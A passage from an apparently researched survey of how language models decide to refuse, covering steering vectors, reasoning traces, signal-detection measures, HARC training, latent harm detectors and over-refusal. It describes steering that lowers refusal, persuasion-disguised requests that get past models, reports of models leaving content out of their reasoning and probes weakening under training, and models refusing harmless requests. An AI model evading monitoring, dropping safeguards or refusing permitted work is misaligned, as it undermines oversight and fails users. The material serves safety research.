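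The refusal direction separated the two outcomes best, but steering with it was brittle. A plausible reason is that the direction reflects the consequences of a decision. By the time a reasoning model refuses, its text usually states the decision, so a direction that tracks the decision will predict refusal very well. Pushing the activations along this direction wouldn't change the assessment behind the decision. The activations would then conflict with the text, which might be why the model kept deliberating.

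The paper proposes that the model has an intuitive harm signal, a line of explicit reasoning, and a coupling between them that determines whether the reasoning overrides the intuition. On this view, the mismatch direction controls the coupling. In support, the model still refused some harmful requests when the researchers applied mismatch steering alone or supplied harmless-looking reasoning alone, but complied when they did both.

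This is closer to a literal conflict than most of the evidence from models that answer immediately, because two signals can disagree about the same request and researchers can change each of them. But both signals are about harm. If the model first registers the wasp request as dangerous and then concludes in its reasoning that the job is manageable in daylight, it has made two assessments of the danger, and possibly neither takes into account that the user needs to use the front door.

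### When the text decides

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) measured how much a model's reasoning affects its replies when nobody steers it, using 2,446 harmful and borderline requests. For each request, a model wrote five chains of thought and then five replies from each. A judge model scored the replies from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores, first across all replies to a request and then across replies that followed the same reasoning.

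| Model | Same request | Same request and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the reasoning reduced the spread by 38% to 93%. Some reduction would occur even if the reasoning had no influence, because the groups are small. For example, if 24 replies refuse and one complies by chance, the standard deviation across all 25 is 0.20, but the average within the five groups is 0.08 because four of them have no variation.

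Chance can't explain the results for some individual requests, however. In one borderline case, a user asked GPT-OSS-20B for a social media post arguing that surrogacy should be illegal. The model wrote the post all ten times after two of its five chains of thought and refused all ten times after the other three, so its decision depended on which reasoning it had written.

To find which part of the reasoning settled the outcome, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut it off after each sentence and let the model continue. They tested 32 requests per model, chosen because the reasoning clearly determined the outcome. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence was often enough to settle it. When a user wanted insulting comments about a classmate, the model refused every time if its reasoning opened by describing what "the user is asking for". It almost always complied if the reasoning opened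 with "I need to come up with some comments". The same openings had nearly the same effect on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the same larger model.

Both openings describe the same task, and neither mentions a reason for or against helping. So this looks more like pressure to continue what a reply has already begun, which Lindsey and colleagues saw within single sentences, than like weighing reasons. GPT-OSS-20B's behavior looks more like weighing, because its outcome settled gradually during its reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson also found, in 17 cases, that its deliberation could often reverse or cause a refusal.

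### When the decision comes first

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion after studying four models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a probe on the activation at the first token of the reasoning, and it predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, even though the token's text predicted almost nothing.

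The researchers then looked for swings in the reasoning, from sentences that favoured refusing to sentences that favoured answering, or the reverse. Only 15% to 34% of the chains of thought contained one. For each swing, the researchers sampled 100 replies from just before it and 100 from just after. Between 71% and 92% of the swings made no significant difference to the replies, and about three quarters came when at least 95% of the replies already agreed.

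Some of these swings could hardly have changed the outcome. If 97% of replies are already refusals and the text turns towards refusing, the refusal rate can rise by at most three percentage points. A turn away from the settled outcome is a fairer test, but the figures combine both kinds of swing. Swings seldom had a significant effect, but when they did, the replies moved in the direction of the text 87% to 98% of the time.

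Turning on reasoning didn't make the models Ri and colleagues tested better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Between 70% and 97% of requests kept the same majority outcome. Three models complied more with both kinds of request, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. If reasoning made models explicitly weigh helpfulness against harm, at least one should have refused more harmful requests and complied with more harmless ones. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) trained models to decide whether a request is safe before they reason. Those models balanced harmful compliance against over-refusal better than models trained by two other methods.

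The two sets of results can be reconciled. GPT-OSS-20B's average standard deviation would be 0.045 if one request in eleven split evenly and all the others always had the same outcome. A probe could then predict most outcomes in advance, while the rest would depend on the text the model wrote. Ri and colleagues' probe had a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, which is consistent with some outcomes depending on the text. Borderline requests like the one about the wasp nest are the most likely to do so.

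The early signal also may not be a decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B solve puzzles with several candidate answers, and read its activations just before it mentioned a wrong candidate. Probes identified the candidate it was about to name 97% of the time, but its final answer only 22% of the time, hardly better than chance. A probe can therefore pick up what the model is about to write instead of what it will conclude. In Qwen3-8B's reasoning about exam questions, however, the final answer was easier to read than the candidate it was about to name.

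For refusal, the activation at the first token may encode how the reasoning will open, and an opening sentence can determine the outcome. Ri and colleagues controlled for only the first token, not the rest of the sentence. Researchers could supply an opening that usually leads to the outcome the probe did not predict. If the reply followed that opening, the model had not yet made a firm decision.

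Evidence from other kinds of decision is divided too. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict whether a model would use a software tool from its activations before it began reasoning. Steering those activations changed 7% to 79% of the choices, and the model often justified the change in its reasoning. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play songs, but when steered towards using a tool, it justified turning the volume up to 100. This shows that models can rationalise a choice that researchers impose. It doesn't show that models normally choose before they reason, because the researchers kept steering while the model wrote.

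*Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that can act or abstain and found that their decisions were hard to detect until late in the reasoning. Three quarters of the way through, a probe did no better than a text-only classifier, with an AUROC of about 0.64 to 0.68. The probe's AUROC reached 0.976 at the end, but by then it may only have been detecting a conclusion the model had written down.

Even when a model's reasoning settles on a decision, the reply doesn't always follow it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* tracked a probe's refusal score through the reasoning of several models. In models with weak safety training, the score stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped sharply just before the reply. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop.

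### Weighing without writing

Researchers can use written reasoning to test whether a model weighs helpfulness against harmlessness, without probes or steering. For the wasp request, a researcher could write a chain of thought with one sentence about the blocked front door and one about the ladder, then strengthen or delete each sentence separately. If the decision is a contest between the two considerations, deleting the sentence about the door should make refusal more likely, whereas if it is a strict gate, only the sentence about the ladder should matter.

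The test works only if the model weighs helpfulness against harmlessness in its written reasoning, and the most capable models have less and less need to do so. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models before release, finds that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, including their reliance on written reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

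The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without writing as their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's findings, that some of the properties are weakening faster than they expected.

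Weighing a blocked front door against a fall from a ladder probably takes much less unwritten reasoning than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a frontier model could consider both before it writes anything. A signal at the first token, like the one Ri and colleagues found, might therefore result from weighing the two rather than show that the model didn't weigh them. The user's need for the front door could also affect the reply even if the written reasoning never mentions it.

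For these models, researchers would have to vary the need stated in the request and measure its effect on refusal with and without written reasoning. If adding "this is the only door" lowers the refusal rate by the same amount either way, the model can weigh the need in its activations alone. If it lowers the rate only when the model reasons in writing, the model relies partly on the written text to weigh the need.

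## Steering the trade-off and predicting failures

A developer might want a model to stop refusing the wasp nest request, or to know in advance which similar requests it will get wrong. The four accounts of refusal suggest different ways to do this. If helpfulness and harmlessness compete, the developer can strengthen one or weaken the other. But the change would affect every request in the same direction, so a model that gives the ladder instructions more readily should also answer more requests it ought to refuse. If refusal is a sequence of stages, the developer can repair the detector if the model misjudges the danger, or the link from detection to refusal if the model detects the danger but answers anyway. A good repair should reduce both needless refusals and harmful answers.

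The view that values share one scale is more useful for prediction. Che and Wu's priority margin could predict which value a reply would favour before the reply began, so a developer could use it to flag doubtful requests for a second check. If refusal has many mechanisms, a single steering vector will probably affect some the developer didn't mean to change and make the model respond worse to harmless requests.

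### A lower threshold or better judgment

When a model starts to refuse more harmful requests, it may have become better at recognising harm or just readier to refuse. Signal detection theory separates the two. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, the theory treats an observer as reporting a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Here the signal is a harmful request and the report is a refusal. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests the model refuses (the hit rate) and $F$ is the share of harmless ones it refuses (the false-alarm rate), then

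$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1. A higher $d'$ means the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower $c$ means the model refuses both kinds more often.

Suppose a model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. Its $d'$ is 1 − (−1) = 2 and its $c$ is 0. The table shows two invented changes that each raise the hit rate to 93%.

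| Version | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Stricter system prompt | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Better detector | 93% | 7% | 3.0 | 0.0 |

A developer who looked only at harmful requests would think the two changes equally good. But these measures can't be used to distinguish a contest from a gate. In a contest, giving every request one unit less help has the same effect on refusals as lowering the threshold by one unit, and lowering a gate's threshold also reduces $c$.

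Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used $d'$ and $c$ to study 13 models. They wrote 72 system prompts with eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. The average $c$ was 0.553 under prompts that put answering first and 0.302 under prompts that put refusing first, and it was lower under the refusal-first prompts for all 13 models. At a $d'$ of 2.4, close to the study's average, that drop in $c$ would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%.

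The priority in the system prompt explained 29% of the variation in $c$ that other factors left unexplained, compared with 8% for $d'$. Clearer instructions didn't reliably help the models tell the requests apart. Compared with vague prompts, prompts that stated when to refuse and what to do in uncertain cases lowered $c$ from 0.506 to 0.363 but barely changed $d'$ (2.36 and 2.41). The choice of model affected $d'$ far more than the prompt did.

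The analysis counted only outright refusals as refusals. If a prompt leads a model to answer a harmful request with safe advice instead of refusing, $d'$ falls even though the reply is good. Clarifying questions alone made up about a third of all replies, so this way of scoring could hide a real improvement in judgment. Llama-3.1-8B classified the replies without seeing the requests, and the final labels matched a human rater's on only 69% of a sample.

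Irrelevant content can change how readily a model refuses. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports this effect for a blank image, much as neutral instructions made text models refuse less. A system prompt can therefore shift the balance between the two kinds of mistake, as the contest account suggests, but a developer who wants fewer of both probably has to change the model itself.

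### Steering and its side effects

Steering also tends to change refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, as Joad and colleagues found with their eleven directions. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer methods are more selective. They collected 400 cases in which one of eight open models had answered a harmful request. For each case, they generated nineteen harmful variants, five harmless requests with the same structure, and five harmless requests that reused the key words. If the original request was about how to break into a car, the harmless ones might be about how to wash a car or why break-ins are more common in winter.

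They then steered four small models with four methods:

- AST adds the same refusal vector to every request.
- CAST adds that vector only when the activations resemble those for unsafe requests.
- AlphaSteer learns a vector that changes with the request and should nearly vanish on harmless ones.
- AdaSteer adjusts a refusal vector and a harmfulness vector separately for each request.

The table gives averages across the four models. The last two columns are calculated from those averages.

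| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless neighbours refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 1.6% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| AST | 90.2% | 48.5% | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| CAST | 72.5% | 19.7% | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 10.3% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 16.9% | 2.0 | 0.0 |

All four methods made the models much more likely to refuse, but only AlphaSteer and AdaSteer also improved $d'$, and they did so in every model. AST had the highest hit rate but the lowest $d'$. The hit rates without steering are low by design, because each set of requests starts from a request the model had answered. AlphaSteer and AdaSteer were also trained partly on prompts of the same kind as the test prompts, so they may be less selective on unfamiliar requests.

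A general test of ability can miss this damage. With CAST, Llama-3.1-8B lost only 0.07 points on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but its refusal rate on the harmless neighbours rose by 26.3 points. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 0.52 and 22.0 points. AST did more general damage, lowering MMLU scores by 6 to 22 points.

These side effects fit the view that refusal has many mechanisms, but they aren't strong evidence for it, because a model with a single refusal score would also refuse more harmless requests if a vector raised that score for everything. Canesse and colleagues did find that the method affected which harmless requests were refused. In Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaSteer mostly made the model refuse requests with a similar structure, and rarely those with similar words. But AlphaSteer computes a different vector for each request, so this pattern may reflect what the method learned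 to respond to rather than how the model normally refuses.

### Steering larger models

In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, the researchers steered models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, one layer at a time, on questions that offered a refusal and a compliant answer. They summarised the largest effect in each model as

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

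where $x$ is the number of parameters in billions. This gives 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08, so nearly all of the decline came between the two smaller models. The curve has three adjustable constants and the researchers had only three models, so it would fit many other declines just as well. It is a poor guide to steering a frontier model.

Steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it at all three sizes. The researchers suggest that chat training had already pushed refusal close to its maximum, which left more room to reduce it than to increase it. If the larger models refused more often before steering, the same limit could make them look harder to steer towards refusal.

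Canesse and colleagues repeated their test on Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, and the methods ranked differently. AST, the least selective method in the small models, made Llama-4-Scout refuse 62.5% of harmful requests and only 5.5% of harmless neighbours, a $d'$ of 1.9. AlphaSteer made it refuse 79.7% and 25.2%, a $d'$ of 1.5. So a method that seems selective in a small model may not be the best choice for a large one, even when steering has a strong effect.

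### Training harmfulness and refusal together

If models detect harm but fail to refuse, training could strengthen the link between detection and refusal. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Like Zhao and colleagues, they took a harmfulness direction from the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. They also took a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of the reply, because some disguised requests raised the harmfulness reading only after the model had begun to answer.

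They measured each reading as a cosine, $p_{\text{harm}}$ or $p_{\text{ref}}$, and trained the model on harmful requests to minimize

$$\max(0,\; m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

with $m = 0.5$. If the readings are 0.3 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and it disappears once both reach 0.5. On harmless requests, the training penalizes any reading above zero. The same rules apply to the pair of directions in the reply. Two further terms teach the model to write refusals to harmful requests and keep its answers to harmless ones close to those of the original model.

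The table compares HARC with plain training on example replies from the same data. CoCoNot, like XSTest, contains harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

| Model | Training | Disguised harmful requests answered | XSTest refused | CoCoNot refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
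| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

Plain training reduced harmful answers mainly by making the models more likely to refuse in general. HARC reduced them further and lowered over-refusal in three of the four comparisons. For Llama, $d'$ is 1.4 without extra training, 1.7 after plain training and 3.1 after HARC, if we count every unanswered disguised request as a refusal and use XSTest for the false alarms. The staged account predicts this pattern for a successful repair, and simply rebalancing help against harm couldn't produce it.

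But the experiment doesn't show that the link between harmfulness and refusal improved. The training rule raises both the harmfulness reading and the refusal reading, so it may have improved the model's detection of harm. The rule doesn't directly make one reading depend on the other, and Chua and colleagues describe the coupling as indirect, although the two directions did become more similar in the layers they trained. Plain training also lacked the term that keeps harmless answers close to the original model's, which could explain much of the difference in over-refusal. To test the link, researchers could steer the harmfulness reading upwards by the same amount before and after HARC, and check whether refusal follows more reliably after it.

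HARC helped least with one type of disguised request, which had produced only a weak harm signal when the models read it. The rate of harmful answers to these requests fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% in Qwen. Strengthening the link doesn't help when the harm signal is missing. In Llama-3.1-70B, the rate fell further, from 68.8% to 24.2%, and the rates for the other three types fell below 1%.

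Training on a harm signal can also make a model too cautious. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to discourage replies that scored high along a harmfulness direction in a frozen copy of the model. Mistral-7B's average harmfulness score on one set of requests fell from 0.70 to 0.01. But the share of safe XSTest requests it answered fell from 98% to 80%, and on XSTest requests that weren't used to choose the final version, it fell from 91% to 67%. Fel and colleagues describe this as "a few more refusals", which seems too mild for a refusal rate that rose from 9% to 33%. The model probably became too cautious because a refusal scores low on harm whatever the request, and the only part of the training that favoured useful answers was a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour.

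They also found that training can make a probe less reliable at warning of harmful answers. When they trained the model directly against a probe's reading, the probe's AUROC for detecting harmful answers fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. A newly fitted probe recovered most of the accuracy, so the model still held the information in a different form. When they used an internal reading only to score the text, without directly adjusting the activations behind it, the original probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.84.

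### Detecting harm before the reply

Zhao and colleagues' detector, Latent Guard, uses the harm signal without retraining the model. It flags a request if the activations at the end of the user's instruction are, on average across layers, closer to those for harmful requests than harmless ones.

Zhao and colleagues tested Latent Guard on harmful requests that had used persuasion to get past the model. In Qwen2, it classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify unsafe content. They report that Latent Guard was also particularly good at identifying harmless requests that the model had refused. If the model refused the wasp request but Latent Guard classified it as harmless, a developer could have the model try again.

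The persuasion figure is only a hit rate, because every request in that test was harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, using 15 models and 2,248 reworded requests. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless requests as the model itself refused, typically about 4.5%.

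| Detector | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 23% |
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Text classifier based on sentence meaning | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard's method, applied at the end of the prompt | 44% |

Latent Guard did worse than the model's own refusals in 13 of the 15 models and better in none. Persuasive wording weakened it in all 15. Zhao and colleagues tested only requests that the model had already failed to refuse, so its own refusals could not catch any of them. The two studies therefore don't strictly contradict each other, but Latent Guard's advantage in Qwen2 doesn't seem to hold more generally.

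Taking the harm reading at the end of the prompt instead of the end of the instruction improved detection, but the reading then mostly followed the model's own decision. Mishra and colleagues tested this with pairs of models, using requests that one model refused and the other answered. Their measure is 0 if the harm scores rank these requests the same way in both models, and about 0.45 if each score reflects only how likely its own model is to refuse. Latent Guard scored 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the end of the prompt, which extends Zhao and colleagues' results at these two tokens to more models. Developers must therefore choose between a reading that is more independent of the model's decision but misses more harm, and one that catches more harm but largely repeats that decision.

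Part of the gain at the end of the prompt came from how they counted refusals, which was by searching for stock phrases. They checked 135 replies to harmful requests that contained none of these phrases, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals worded differently.

These results make it less likely that models usually detect the harm in a disguised request but the detection fails to trigger a refusal. If that were the usual failure, Latent Guard should have caught many of the harmful requests that the models answered, and so caught more than the models refused. The models do contain some information about harm that their refusals don't use. In all 15 models, a probe trained on 2,000 examples of each class detected harm behind persuasive wording better than a text classifier trained on the same examples. Overall, though, the probe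 caught no larger a share of harmful requests than the models refused.

Latent Guard may also be less useful for over-refusal than it first appeared. Because every model may be more likely to refuse some requests, Mishra and colleagues compared only requests that the other models refused equally often. In 6 of the 15 models, Latent Guard still gave higher harm scores to the harmless requests the model refused than to those it answered. In these models, Latent Guard would tend to repeat some of the mistaken refusals it was meant to correct.

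The priority margin can't show whether favouring a value is a mistake. A margin towards harmlessness on the wasp request would predict a refusal, but the developer would still have to judge whether the user should get the steps. The margin would be most useful if it could identify requests that the model answers differently on different attempts, since a single reply wouldn't reveal the inconsistency.

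### Refusals in production systems

In a production system, some refusals come from a separate classifier that checks the request or a filter that checks the output. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these from refusals that the model writes. On one set of difficult harmless requests, an input classifier blocked 17.4% of those sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%, so the classifier caused about 74% of the apparent over-refusal. Steering or retraining the model would not have changed the classifier's decisions.

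The same study found that searching for stock refusal phrases is a poor way to measure refusal in production models. The search gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while a judge found 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, the search undercounted refusals, finding 7.0% compared with the judge's 11.5%.

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each, which is too few to rank these models by $d'$. The set that all 13 models shared had eight harmful requests, so one reply could change the hit rate by 12.5 percentage points.

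These studies measured only the systems' behaviour, so they can't show whether Opus 5 refused requests because it mistook them for harmful ones or because of something else in them. Anthropic's researchers have traced refusals inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much older model, and could do the same for a current one. They could compare the harm signal at the end of the instruction between harmless requests the model refuses and similar ones it answers. A stronger signal in the refused requests would suggest repairing the harm detector, while equal signals would suggest examining the processing that follows it.
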